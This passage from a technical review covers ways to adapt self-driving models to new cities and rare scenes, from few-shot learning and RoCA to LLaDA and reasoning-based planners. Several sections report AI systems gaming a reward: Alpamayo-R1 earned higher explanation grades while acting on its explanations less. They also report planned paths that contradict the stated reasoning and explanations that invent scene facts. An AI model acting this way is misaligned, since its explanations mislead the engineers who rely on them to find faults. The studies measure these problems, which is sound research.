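The best evidence concerns additional recordings rather than larger weights. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used about 4 million demonstrations, many of them from ordinary traffic. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, and they are a different team from the one behind CoIRL-AD. They chose two kinds of side-road scene that their model handled badly and added examples of those scenes while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. Doubling the examples reduced path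 error in those scenes by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling them reduced it by 22.8% to 32.9%.

These gains are large for the amount of data. The same study found that average path error falls in proportion to X^(−0.188), where X is the total number of demonstrations. Doubling the whole dataset would therefore reduce average error by 12%, and quadrupling it by 23%. A few hundred or a few thousand targeted recordings improved the two weak scenes about as much as millions of general recordings would improve performance on average.

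Giving existing clips more weight in training would probably help less because, like repeating them, it adds no variety. It is most useful when a company already has many different examples but common scenes still dominate training.

### Recognising a new object from a few pictures

If the car only needs to recognise a new kind of object, such as a local ambulance, it may not need any retraining. A trained perception network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar objects usually have similar values. Developers can average the embeddings of a few labelled examples:

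c = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, and c is the prototype of the new class. The system gives each new object the label of the nearest prototype. For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers and three ambulances lie at (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 3). Their average, (3, 4), is the ambulance prototype. If the prototype for delivery vans is at (6, 4), an object at (4, 4) is 1 unit from the ambulance prototype and 2 from the van prototype, so the system labels it an ambulance.

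The method leaves every weight unchanged, so nothing the network learned earlier is lost. It can still cause new mistakes, since white vans that the system used to label correctly may now match the ambulance prototype. It also works badly if the class includes two very different designs, because their average may resemble neither. And it only works if the network's features already capture the relevant differences. If the original training produced nearly identical features for all box-shaped vehicles, five photographs of ambulances will not be enough to tell ambulances from the rest.

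Few-shot accuracy is modest even on standard image benchmarks. *FSDAM* (2025) cites a score of 48.1% with five images per class for PANet, which labels pixels by this kind of comparison. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. Methods that also have to locate objects typically reach an average precision of 15% to 30% with 10 to 30 examples. Such scores would be far too low for the only component that detects ambulances. Even when an ambulance is labelled correctly, the car will make way only if its planner already does so for other ambulances.

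### Training a model to adapt quickly

Meta-learning prepares a model for later fine-tuning. Developers divide the training data into many small tasks, for instance one per city, and split each task into support examples and held-out examples. Training then has two steps:

1. Adapt a copy of the model to one city with its support examples: θ′ = θ − α∇L(support examples; θ).
2. Choose the starting weights θ so that the adapted weights θ′ have a low error on the held-out examples, on average over all the cities.

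Ordinary training looks for weights that work well immediately, while meta-learning looks for weights that work well after one or a few training steps. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its error is θ²/2 in city A and 0.1 × (θ − 10)²/2 in city B. The best value is 0 for A and 10 for B. Ordinary training on both cities settles at about 0.9, because the same distance from the best value produces ten times as much error in A as in B.

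After arriving in a city, the model now takes one step with α = 1. In A, the step ends at exactly 0, wherever it starts. In B, it covers only a tenth of the distance to 10. Meta-learning therefore sets the starting value to 10, from which the model can reach the best value in either city. But if the model drives in A before adapting, its error is 50, so this would be dangerous for a car that has to drive before it has any local examples.

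Few teams have taken the method beyond research benchmarks. An image-recognition benchmark can generate thousands of small tasks by drawing different classes from one dataset, but the usual driving datasets cover only a handful of cities. The second step also has to calculate how a change in θ affects the result of the first, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Faster training would also rarely help a company much, because collecting local data and testing the updated model take much longer than a few hours of fine-tuning.

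*FSDAM* describes few-shot learning in driving as underexplored. Yasarla and colleagues survey methods for predicting or planning paths in new places and name one meta-learning method, Dual-TT, which simulates domain shifts during training.

### How RoCA relates a new scene to stored ones

RoCA, a method from Yasarla and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, adds a Gaussian process to an end-to-end model. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from similar known cases and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.

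The end-to-end model first summarises the car's situation as a list of numbers e, called a token. RoCA has a codebook of 112 groups, each with 64 learned tokens. Of these groups, 48 represent movements of the car itself and 64 represent movements of other road users. Every stored token belongs to a path from recorded human driving. RoCA assigns e to the most suitable group and compares it with that group's 64 tokens. In slightly simplified notation, it then calculates:

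predicted path = a + k K⁻¹ W

variance = κ(e, e) − k K⁻¹ kᵀ + s²

The function κ measures the similarity between two tokens, equalling 1 when they are identical and approaching 0 when they are very different. The row k contains the similarity of e to each stored token, and the matrix K contains the similarities of the stored tokens to one another. The average path of the group is a, and W lists how each stored path differs from that average. The last term, s², is a small learned allowance for noise.

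If only one stored token is relevant and there is no noise, a similarity of 0.9 to the new scene moves the prediction 90% of the way from the average path to the stored one and gives a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A similarity of 0.1 moves it only 10% of the way and gives a variance of 0.99. With several tokens, K⁻¹ prevents near-duplicates from counting as independent evidence.

The variance does not depend on W, so it reflects only how familiar the scene looks. It can reveal an unfamiliar road layout, but not that a familiar red light requires a different action in New York, unless the token also contains some information about the city.

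During the original training, developers can use RoCA's predictions as an additional target for the end-to-end model, which adds no computing time in the car. The car can also follow RoCA's own predicted path, which increased the time per prediction from 133 to 167 milliseconds for the small version of SparseDrive. In a new city, the model can train on RoCA's predictions even if nobody has extracted the driver's true path from the local recordings. If that path is available, the model trains on both.

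Yasarla and colleagues say that the variance gives uncertain cases more importance, but their published training formula divides each error by the variance, which gives those cases less. The formula also subtracts log σ, where the standard formula for a Gaussian adds it. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because it would reward the model for ever greater uncertainty.

The next table gives average path errors in metres for transfers between Boston and Singapore. "Labels" means the human driver's recorded path in the new city.

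| Method | VAD-T, Boston → Singapore | VAD-T, Singapore → Boston | SparseDrive, Boston → Singapore | SparseDrive, Singapore → Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| RoCA in original training only | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| RoCA adaptation without labels | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with labels | 1.19 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| RoCA adaptation with labels | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

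RoCA with labels had the lowest error in every column. Without labels, RoCA beat ordinary fine-tuning for VAD-T but not for SparseDrive. Collision rates also fell. For SparseDrive in Singapore, the rate fell from 0.174% without adaptation to 0.114% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.096% with RoCA and labels.

Training and test streets overlap in nuScenes, so local fine-tuning may have taught the models particular streets as well as the city's general layout. Testing on streets outside the local data would show how much of the gain applies elsewhere in the city.

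Yasarla and colleagues also tested rare manoeuvres within nuScenes, without moving to a new city. For three-point turns, VAD-T's path error fell from 1.83 metres to 1.72 when RoCA guided the training, and to 1.41 with RoCA's own prediction. Using RoCA's own prediction also reduced the error from 1.75 to 0.95 metres for setting off after a stop, and from 1.32 to 1.00 for overtaking.

They left out collision rates because there were too few samples to give stable figures, and the path errors may be unreliable for the same reason. Suppose there were 20 independent samples of a three-point turn, and the difference between the two models' errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre. The 95% margin of error would be about 0.44 metres, slightly more than the measured improvement of 0.42 metres. Samples taken half a second apart in the same turn would provide even less evidence than independent ones.

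A lower error means the planned paths were closer to what the recorded drivers did over the next three seconds, but it doesn't measure whether the car could complete the turn, since a three-point turn takes much longer and a driver can do it safely in more than one way. The choice of model mattered more than RoCA here. SparseDrive, which receives data on the car's own motion, had an error of only 0.79 metres before RoCA reduced it to 0.61.

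### How quickly error falls with local data

The same paper provides a learning curve for SparseDrive, which Yasarla and colleagues fine-tuned on 5%, 10% and 15% of the training samples from the new city. They did not report sample counts, but a rough estimate is possible because their training set had about 22,000 samples and *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* gives Boston's share of the nuScenes training data as 55.8%. In the table, ordinary fine-tuning uses random samples, while RoCA chooses the samples with the highest variance. Path errors are in metres.

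| Local samples | Ordinary, in Boston | RoCA, in Boston | Ordinary, in Singapore | RoCA, in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 5% (500 to 600) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 10% (1,000 to 1,200) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 15% (1,500 to 1,800) | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 100% (10,000 to 12,000) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the first 5% of the data produced 72% of the total improvement in Boston but only 4% in Singapore. A company that used Boston's curve to plan a move to Singapore would have collected far too little data. RoCA made Singapore's curve steeper. At 5% of the data, most of that gain came from its training method, while choosing uncertain samples helped more at 15%.

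At two samples per second, 600 samples amount to five minutes of driving. But random selection spreads them over hundreds of recordings, so they vary much more than samples from a single five-minute drive would.

A driving model can improve somewhat without labels. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* adapted the Boston-trained SparseDrive to Singapore during testing. Path error fell from 1.32 to 1.25 metres in Holland Village, from 1.06 to 0.90 in One-North and from 1.08 to 0.98 in Queenstown. This closed 10% to 36% of the gap with Boston.

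None of these curves covers the range from one to a few dozen examples. The term "few-shot" can also refer to much larger amounts of data, and *MVAdapt* (2026) uses it for about 37,000 frames of a new vehicle in a simulator, roughly 3% of the full training data. The ten labelled German scenes that corrected the American car detector are closer to the usual meaning, but they adjusted the detector to the sizes of local cars and did not update a driving model.

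A curve for one skill may also predict another poorly. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the benefit of more data differs considerably between keeping a lane, changing lanes and turning, and that open-loop performance does not translate directly into closed-loop driving. Zheng and colleagues found a power law in open-loop tests but not in closed-loop ones, where safety and comfort improved quickly at first and then more slowly. Li and colleagues recorded a stronger disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. After updates with stored examples, PlanTF's path error over eight seconds fell by 1.5 metres, but its closed-loop score did not improve.

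*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Waymo's much larger scaling study is a more encouraging exception. If path error falls after a small local update, that justifies moving on to closed-loop tests but does not replace them.

### Fifty clips of a hook turn

Suppose a company has 50 clips of Melbourne's hook turn, recorded at ten junctions, and a model trained on ordinary right turns elsewhere in Australia. The numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named.

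The company first sets aside the 15 clips from three of the junctions for testing and keeps the other 35 for training. Splitting the clips at random would put the same junctions in both sets, and the model could pass the test by remembering them.

It then chooses 10,000 older clips for the mix. Many of them should show ordinary right turns, because the model could otherwise easily learn to keep left before every right turn. To tell which kind of turn to make, the model also needs either clips that clearly show the hook-turn signs or a map that marks the hook-turn junctions.

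Each training batch contains 6 new clips and 54 old ones. After 200 batches, the model has seen each new clip about 34 times and each old one about once. After 1,000 batches, it would have seen each new clip about 170 times, so the company stops early and compares several saved versions. It should choose the version that does best on a few further clips set aside for this purpose. The 15 test clips must stay unused until the end.

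An adapter is a sensible place to start because the company can switch it on only in Melbourne. As long as the switch works, the adapter cannot make the driving worse in other cities, so the remaining tests can concentrate on Melbourne. If the company changes all the weights instead, it has to test the model in every city it serves.

The company then runs the closed-loop test of the hook turn itself. If the model handles all 15 test scenes correctly, the company can be 95% confident only that the model fails in fewer than about 18% of such turns. That would justify supervised driving at more junctions, but not removing the driver.

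To check whether an update has damaged the model, developers run the old and new versions through the same 1,000 ordinary scenes. Suppose the old model passed 900. The new one fails 30 of those and passes 18 that the old one failed, so the pass rate drops from 90% to 88.8%. If each changed result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the drop is weak evidence of damage.

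Even the number of changed scenes may mean little. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, planners trained with the same method but different random seeds had different pass-or-fail results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenes. By that standard, 48 changes in 1,000 scenes is unremarkable. The company should look at which scenes changed. If 12 of the 30 new failures are ordinary right turns, and such turns make up a tenth of the test, the update has probably damaged that skill. The company can add more of these turns to the training mix, retrain from the original model and test on scenes it has not used before.

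Types of scene with few examples need more tests. If the 1,000 scenes include only ten roundabouts and the new model passes them all, it could still fail at one roundabout in four. Li and colleagues calculated that with 56 scenes they could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17 in the average score. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take roughly 440 to 630 scenes.

At least one kind of scene should be left out of both the new clips and the old examples mixed with them, to test whether the update changes driving in scenes it didn't include. Li and colleagues left high-speed driving out of their updates for this reason. Diffusion Planner's path error in those scenes rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres even with stored examples, although the model forgot little about the groups in the mix. More than half of the rise appeared after the first update, when they also changed how they averaged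 the weights, which may have contributed. In Melbourne, the company could leave out roads along the beach and check whether the car drives differently there after the update.

### Choosing a method

The boundaries in this table are approximate, since 50 varied clips can be worth more than 500 from one street.

| Local examples | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings without labels | Adaptation with a teacher such as RoCA | The teacher repeats its own mistakes, especially where a familiar scene calls for another action |
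| 1 to 10 labelled objects | Comparison with the average of the examples | The network does not separate the new object from similar ones |
| 10 to 100 clips | An adapter for the city, trained mostly on old data | The model memorises the clips or applies the new behaviour in the wrong places |
| A few examples, plus data from many earlier cities | Meta-learning, still experimental in driving | The new city differs too much from the practice cities |
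| Several hundred to a few thousand samples | Fine-tuning on a mix, with more weight on rare cases and selection by uncertainty | Path error improves while closed-loop driving does not |
| 10,000 samples or more | Fine-tuning all the weights on a mix, or retraining on all the data | Forgetting in scenes that neither the mix nor the tests include |

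## Driving with no local examples: written rules and reasoning models

All the methods in the previous section need at least a few recordings or pictures from the new city. But a visitor to New York can learn its rule about turning on red by reading it, without watching anyone drive there. Researchers have tried to replace local data with the general knowledge that language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Some give a language model the local traffic code and have it correct the car's plan. Others train a driving model to write out its reasons before it chooses a path, hoping this will help in scenes unlike any in its training data.

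### Reading the traffic code

Earlier researchers tried to make cars obey traffic law by translating its rules into logical formulas. This takes a lot of work because the law has many rules and exceptions, and engineers have to repeat it for every region. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, left the rules in ordinary language instead. Their system, LLaDA, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 with no further training.

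LLaDA receives four pieces of text: the car's current plan, the local driver's handbook, a description of the scene, and a description of anything unexpected. In one example, a car set up for California is in New York and plans to turn right at a red light, and someone in the cross traffic honks. LLaDA then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the plan and the unexpected event and picks one or two keywords.
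2. A text search finds the paragraphs in the New York handbook that contain those keywords.
3. GPT-4 reads these paragraphs together with the plan and writes a new plan, which is not to turn right on red unless a sign permits it.
4. A planner that accepts instructions in words turns the new plan into a path.

GPT-4 did not give accurate local instructions without the handbook. The search matters because irrelevant parts of the handbook can make GPT-4's answer worse.

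LLaDA barely improved a planner's paths. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Driver, a planner based on an older language model, on the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and tested it in Boston. With LLaDA's guidance, its average path error fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and its collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. A test limited to scenes where the two cities' rules require different actions would have been more informative, because on most stretches of road the only local rule that affects a three-second path is which side to drive on.

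Twenty-four people also rated LLaDA's instructions in eight situations. They judged that the instruction strictly followed the relevant law in about 70% of the ratings, and that it was very or extremely helpful in 83%. People can therefore find an instruction helpful even when they doubt that it is legally correct.

In one published example, a driver from California is on a German highway when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, and LLaDA's instruction is to move right. When traffic slows on a German highway, drivers in the leftmost lane must move left and everyone else must move right, to open a corridor between them. A car in the leftmost lane that followed LLaDA's instruction could block the emergency vehicle.

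LLaDA was also too slow to run continuously in a car, and it needed accurate scene descriptions, which the image-reading version of GPT-4 did not always provide. For fixed rules, such as those for turns on red or Melbourne's hook turn, a company could avoid the delay by looking them up before it starts service, having a person check the answers and storing them in the prior map. This would not help with customs that no handbook mentions, such as the Pittsburgh left.

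Li and colleagues concluded that the field needed a general model made for driving, which could describe scenes more accurately. Nvidia, the chipmaker where they worked, later built one that both describes the scene and plans the driving.

### Models that reason before they plan

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model that also produces a path for the car. The model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a route instruction. It writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, then plans about six seconds of driving as a series of accelerations and curves. Its inputs do not include a traffic code, so its only sources for local rules are its training and signs in the images.

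Recordings of driving do not come with explanations, so Nvidia added them to 700,000 video segments in three steps. The labeller first listed what mattered in the two seconds before the car acted, such as traffic cones in its lane, then chose the car's decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or moving over within the lane, and finally wrote a sentence linking the two. This order kept the explanation from citing something the car could not yet have seen, such as a pedestrian who stepped out a second later. Language models such as GPT-5 did most of the labelling, and Nvidia considered it essential for people to verify about a tenth.

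The model first learns to produce paths, and then to imitate the explanations together with the recorded driving. A final stage of reinforcement learning uses three rewards:

- A large reasoning model grades each explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation.
- A set of rules compares the explanation with the planned path. The reward is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and otherwise 0.
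- A score for the path penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

The second reward, for agreement between explanation and path, was necessary. When Nvidia rewarded only good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the model acted on them less. Agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.53 and path error rose from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. When Nvidia also rewarded agreement, the grade stayed at 4.5, agreement rose to 0.85 and path error fell to 1.92 metres.

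Nvidia also compared a model trained with explanations (before the reinforcement learning) with one fine-tuned only on paths. Each model proposed six paths per scene, and only the best one counted. In difficult scenes, explanations reduced the error from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road 11% of the time with explanations and 17% without. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the uncertainty was two to three percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

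These results do not show how well the model would handle unfamiliar local rules. The test areas were separate from the training areas, but Nvidia's data came from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. A new district in one of those countries has familiar signs and laws.

### Looking up similar cases

A language model can also use examples placed in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. For driving, a company stores past situations with the correct response to each. The system turns the current scene into an embedding, finds the stored cases with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The model's weights don't change, so it keeps what it learned in training. LLaDA works similarly but retrieves paragraphs of law by keyword.

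For Melbourne, one stored case might describe a junction with a hook-turn sign and how a local driver made the turn. The company could add this case on its first day in the city, delete it immediately if it caused trouble, and leave it out of the prompt in other cities.

Retrieval, like recognising objects from a few pictures, works only if the embedding captures the relevant difference. If the network places hook-turn junctions close to ordinary ones, the search may return an ordinary right turn, and the prompt will then support the wrong action.

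Adding a short case should not take much time, because these models process input much faster than they generate text. In *Alpamayo-R1*, processing the images and other input took about 20 milliseconds, while generating an explanation of 40 tokens, or word fragments, took 70.

Several research systems combine driving with retrieval or memory. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions RIV-CoT, which adds retrieval to step-by-step reasoning. But retrieval helps only if the text in the prompt affects the car's path, and LLaDA's improvement of one centimetre suggests that this effect may be small.

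### A test on rare scenes in Germany

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (first released March 2026, since revised), Wagner, Taş and colleagues tested whether reasoning models handle rare scenes better than other models do. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, 400 of them for testing. It includes construction zones, accidents, road closures, heavy rain, snow, night driving, overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour and some ordinary junctions. Each scene has six camera views and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right". In some scenes the car can't carry out the instruction, for example because of oncoming traffic.

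There may be several good ways to handle a rare scene, but under path error, any departure from the recorded driver's choice counts as a mistake. Wagner and colleagues therefore created the Multi-Maneuver Score, which compares the planned path with several reference paths.

| What the planned path most resembles | Score |
|---|---|
| The expert driver's path | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
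| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| None of the reference paths | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without a crash | 1 |
| A crash | 0 |

A path that partly matches one of the first three rows earns part of that row's score. For example, a path that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed reference gets 0.75 × 7, or 5.25. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points, and a path that doesn't fit the car's current motion gets zero.

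To check the score, they compared it with closed-loop results for one driving model in a simulator. The correlation was 0.59, compared with −0.45 for path error (negative is expected, since lower error is better). The new score therefore tracks closed-loop results more closely than path error does, but it accounts for only about a third of their variation.

They then ran publicly available models on the test scenes zero-shot. The table gives average scores and path errors over five seconds.

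| Model | Type | Mean score | Median score | Mean path error | Median path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | End-to-end | 3.29 | 3.50 | 10.90 m | 6.79 m |
| DMAD | End-to-end | 3.52 | 3.50 | 10.04 m | 5.51 m |
| Epona | World model that also plans | 2.74 | 2.50 | 17.67 m | 12.57 m |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning | 3.13 | 2.50 | 22.12 m | 7.92 m |
| OneVL | Reasoning | 3.91 | 3.50 | 3.70 m | 2.72 m |
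| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning | 4.69 | 3.50 | 3.30 m | 2.67 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Reasoning | 5.06 | 3.50 | 2.51 m | 1.91 m |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Three of the four reasoning models did, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below UniAD and had twice UniAD's mean path error. Its median error was much closer to UniAD's, so a small number of very bad paths explain most of the difference in means.

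The models differ in age and training data as well as reasoning. UniAD dates from 2023, and its public version was trained on nuScenes, which has about six hours of driving. Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5, had 80,000 hours of training and test data combined, including driving on European roads. The difference in data alone could explain why the Alpamayo models did better in Germany.

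Even the best models did not do well. Wagner and colleagues interpret an average score of around 4 as typical of a safe path that ignores the instruction. The medians seem less reassuring, because 3.5 is the score for a smooth path that resembles none of the references, and such a path may break traffic rules. A model that matched the expert perfectly in 18% of scenes and matched no reference in the rest would average about 4.7, almost the same as Alpamayo 1.5.

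### Whether the path follows the reasoning

A model's explanation may call for slowing down and steering left around a closed lane while its planned path continues straight ahead at the same speed. Wagner and colleagues measured how often such disagreements occur. For each scene, they compared the acceleration and steering in the explanation with those in the path, both for the first three seconds and for the last two. They used a small language model to turn each part of the explanation into an embedding and match it to the closest action on a fixed list, such as "decelerate slightly". They classified the path with separate rules.

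All four actions matched in only 14% of scenes for Alpamayo 2 and 16% for Alpamayo 1.5. Of the ten models tested, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 did best at 50% and Molmo2-ER did worst at 3%. General-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 30% to 39% in English, and the problem persisted when they reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

Matching all four actions is a strict standard. Alpamayo 2 got 56% of the individual actions right, or 67% when the classifier's second choice also counted. Wagner and colleagues consider these figures close enough to rule out borderline classifications as the cause, but counting the second choice removed a quarter of the model's mismatches. The test may also suit the Alpamayo models badly, because Nvidia's training explanations contain at most one decision about speed and one about steering, while the test looks for two of each. Nvidia measured much better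 agreement in *Alpamayo-R1*, possibly in part because of this difference and because it had trained that model to pass its own check.

Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the explanation or the path was better when the two disagreed. They extracted the actions from each explanation and used a simple model of how a car moves to turn them into a new path. They also removed the reasoning, either by hiding it from the part of the model that produces the path or by cutting it off. The table gives the mean scores for the driving models.

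| Model | Scenes in which all four actions match | Original score | Score when the car carries out the stated actions | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 5.10 |

Carrying out the stated actions improved the score for eight of the ten models. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason adequately about what to do but fail to turn that reasoning into a path. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, whose paths scored better than their stated actions.

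The method used to produce the new paths makes both findings harder to interpret. The researchers tuned it on the dataset's own training scenes, so some of the gain for weak models may come from a smoother path adapted to local driving. The method also loses so much detail that the human expert's own actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 when put through it. The Alpamayo models may have lost points because commands like "steer slightly to the left" are too coarse to describe a good path, even when the reasoning behind them is sound.

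The results without reasoning are easier to interpret. No model changed by more than 0.17 points, and three of the four improved slightly. The researchers also made the text from the two Alpamayo models more random until it became a jumble of symbols and word fragments. Agreement between text and path fell sharply, but the paths remained mostly sensible. The part of the model that produces the path can also use the image data directly, so it probably relies mainly on that. In OneVL, the written explanation cannot affect the path, because the model calculates the path from internal values and a separate component writes the text.

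The text that Alpamayo 1.5 writes while driving is therefore not the reason it does better than UniAD on these scenes. This also makes a readable explanation less useful for finding faults. If a car passes a stopped school bus and its log contains a correct explanation of why it should stop, engineers still do not know what determined the path.

### What reasoning adds during training

Reasoning may still help a model learn. The best evidence comes from *nuReasoning*, the dataset mentioned earlier that includes a rare object only if the car has to respond to it. The self-driving company Motional built it with the University of California, Los Angeles. Kannan (2026), a vice president at Motional, writes in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that it has 20,000 clips, or about 105 hours, selected from 10,000 hours of human driving. The nuReasoning paper lists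 the cities as Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston, but Kannan lists Singapore instead of Boston.

The clips have three kinds of explanation. Spatial explanations describe where things are and how they move. Decision explanations give the driver's reasons for acting, and counterfactual explanations state whether other actions would have been safe, unsafe or merely worse.

The benchmark scores five-second paths from 0 to 100 in an open-loop test. Half of the score depends on similarity to the human driver, and the rest depends on progress and comfort. Collisions or leaving the road reduce the total. All the models in the table except Alpamayo 1.5 trained on the dataset. nuVLA is the researchers' own vision-language-action model.

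| Model | Training on the dataset | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | None (zero-shot) | 50.45 |
| UniAD | Paths and labelled surroundings | 55.65 |
| AutoVLA | Paths and decision explanations | 59.05 |
| nuVLA | Paths only | 64.98 |
| nuVLA | Paths and all three kinds of explanation | 73.09 |

UniAD did much worse than Alpamayo 1.5 in Germany, but here, after training on similar scenes, it did better. Relevant examples helped more than Alpamayo's general knowledge. UniAD's advantage was mainly in style. Its paths were much more like those of Motional's drivers, but the two models were about equally good at avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

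Comparing the two versions of nuVLA is more informative about reasoning, because they have the same design and trained on the same clips. Training on explanations raised the score by 8 points, even though the model wrote none during the test. Another version, trained to write out its decision and reasons before planning, scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for the equivalent model that planned directly.

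This fits the German results. Explanations seem to teach a model which features of a scene matter, and once it has learned this, writing out explanations while driving adds little. However, nuVLA learned from 17,000 training clips, so its improvement does not show that a company could get the same benefit by explaining 50 clips of a hook turn.

General-purpose models have a different weakness. They can often describe a scene without being able to locate the objects in it precisely. On questions from *nuReasoning*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% of multiple-choice geometry questions correctly but gave correct coordinates only 2.4% of the time. It never predicted an object's movement over five seconds with an average error within one metre. Fine-tuning raised one smaller model's share of correct coordinates from almost zero to 46% and cut its average error in predicting movement from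 139 to 20 metres, though its predictions still practically never came within one metre.

### Delay, invented facts and leaked test scenes

The car keeps moving while the model writes an explanation. nuVLA took 0.2 seconds to plan directly and 1.7 seconds when it reasoned first. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 3 metres in the shorter time and 23 metres in the longer one. Alpamayo-R1 keeps its explanations short, so planning with reasoning took only 99 milliseconds, compared with 29 without it. At the same speed, a car travels about one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. But Nvidia measured this on a powerful workstation graphics card with images from only two cameras, and a production car may have a slower computer and more cameras.

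Delay is acceptable if reasoning prevents a serious mistake. A stronger objection than the delay is that reasoning has hardly any effect on the quality of the path in KITScenes LongTail, which consists mostly of the rare scenes that call for reasoning.

Language models also invent facts. *Alpamayo-R1* notes that a model trained only to imitate explanations may cite causes that are not in the scene. In one example, such a model described a construction site as an ordinary road and overlooked the barriers. Reinforcement learning corrected this error, but the reward came from another language model, which can also make mistakes.

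Invented facts can enter the training data too. Gemini drafted the explanations of decisions in *nuReasoning* and the judgements about alternative actions (counterfactuals). Before any corrections, human experts agreed with about 85% of the explanations and 76% of the judgements. Two experts then reviewed the labels in turn, corrected mistakes and left out cases they could not resolve. A company that skipped this review to save money in a new city would train its model on many wrong explanations.

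The weak link between a model's written explanation and its planned path provides some safety, because an obstacle invented in the explanation may never affect the steering. If developers succeed in making the path follow the reasoning, as Nvidia's agreement reward is meant to do, this protection disappears and the reasoning has to be reliable enough to control a car.

A last objection is that some test scenes may not be new to the models. General-purpose models train on huge amounts of web data, which may include public driving datasets, videos of the same streets or discussions of the same rules. Memorized answers make the results too optimistic for researchers who want to measure how a model handles situations that weren't in its training data, although a company entering a new city can use a rule equally well whether the model worked it out or memorized it.

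Published scores cannot show how large this effect is. *nuReasoning* reduces the risk by keeping 1,000 test clips private, and Nvidia kept its test areas separate from its training areas. Even with these steps, a vision-language model may have learned about the same cities before its driving training began. A stricter test would use recordings made after the model's training had ended, in a place with an unusual rule, and compare the model's driving with and without the relevant handbook page.

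## Getting more examples: searching recordings and generating scenes

After a car fails in an unusual scene, its developer usually has only one recording of the failure, but fine-tuning works better with dozens or hundreds of varied examples. The developer may already have more examples in its archive. If not, engineers can generate similar scenes or send cars out to record them.

### Saving unusual moments on the car

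A car's cameras and lidar produce far more data than a company can afford to upload and keep, so software on the car saves short clips when a trigger fires. A trigger is a simple rule, such as "save the last 20 seconds if the driver brakes hard". Other triggers respond to a takeover by the safety driver, conflicting camera and lidar readings, or a large difference between the software's planned path and the path a human driver took. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) mentions daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles.

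Most of these triggers depend on a reaction. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus at a steady speed, nobody brakes or takes over, and the car may save nothing. *nuReasoning* has a similar gap because it accepts a scene only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour. This rule works for recordings of attentive human drivers, but in a driverless fleet it would leave out the scenes in which the car should have reacted and didn't. Companies can catch some of these scenes by saving random clips and collecting outside reports, such as a school district's videos.

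### Searching the archive

Engineers once searched recordings with hand-written rules, such as "speed below 5 miles per hour and a pedestrian within 3 metres". Text search is more flexible. A vision-language model turns a query such as "sofa on the highway" into an embedding, and the search returns the clips with the closest embeddings. The query can also be an image of the original failure. As early as 2022, Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, described searches in ordinary language across 200 petabytes of Mobileye's driving data.

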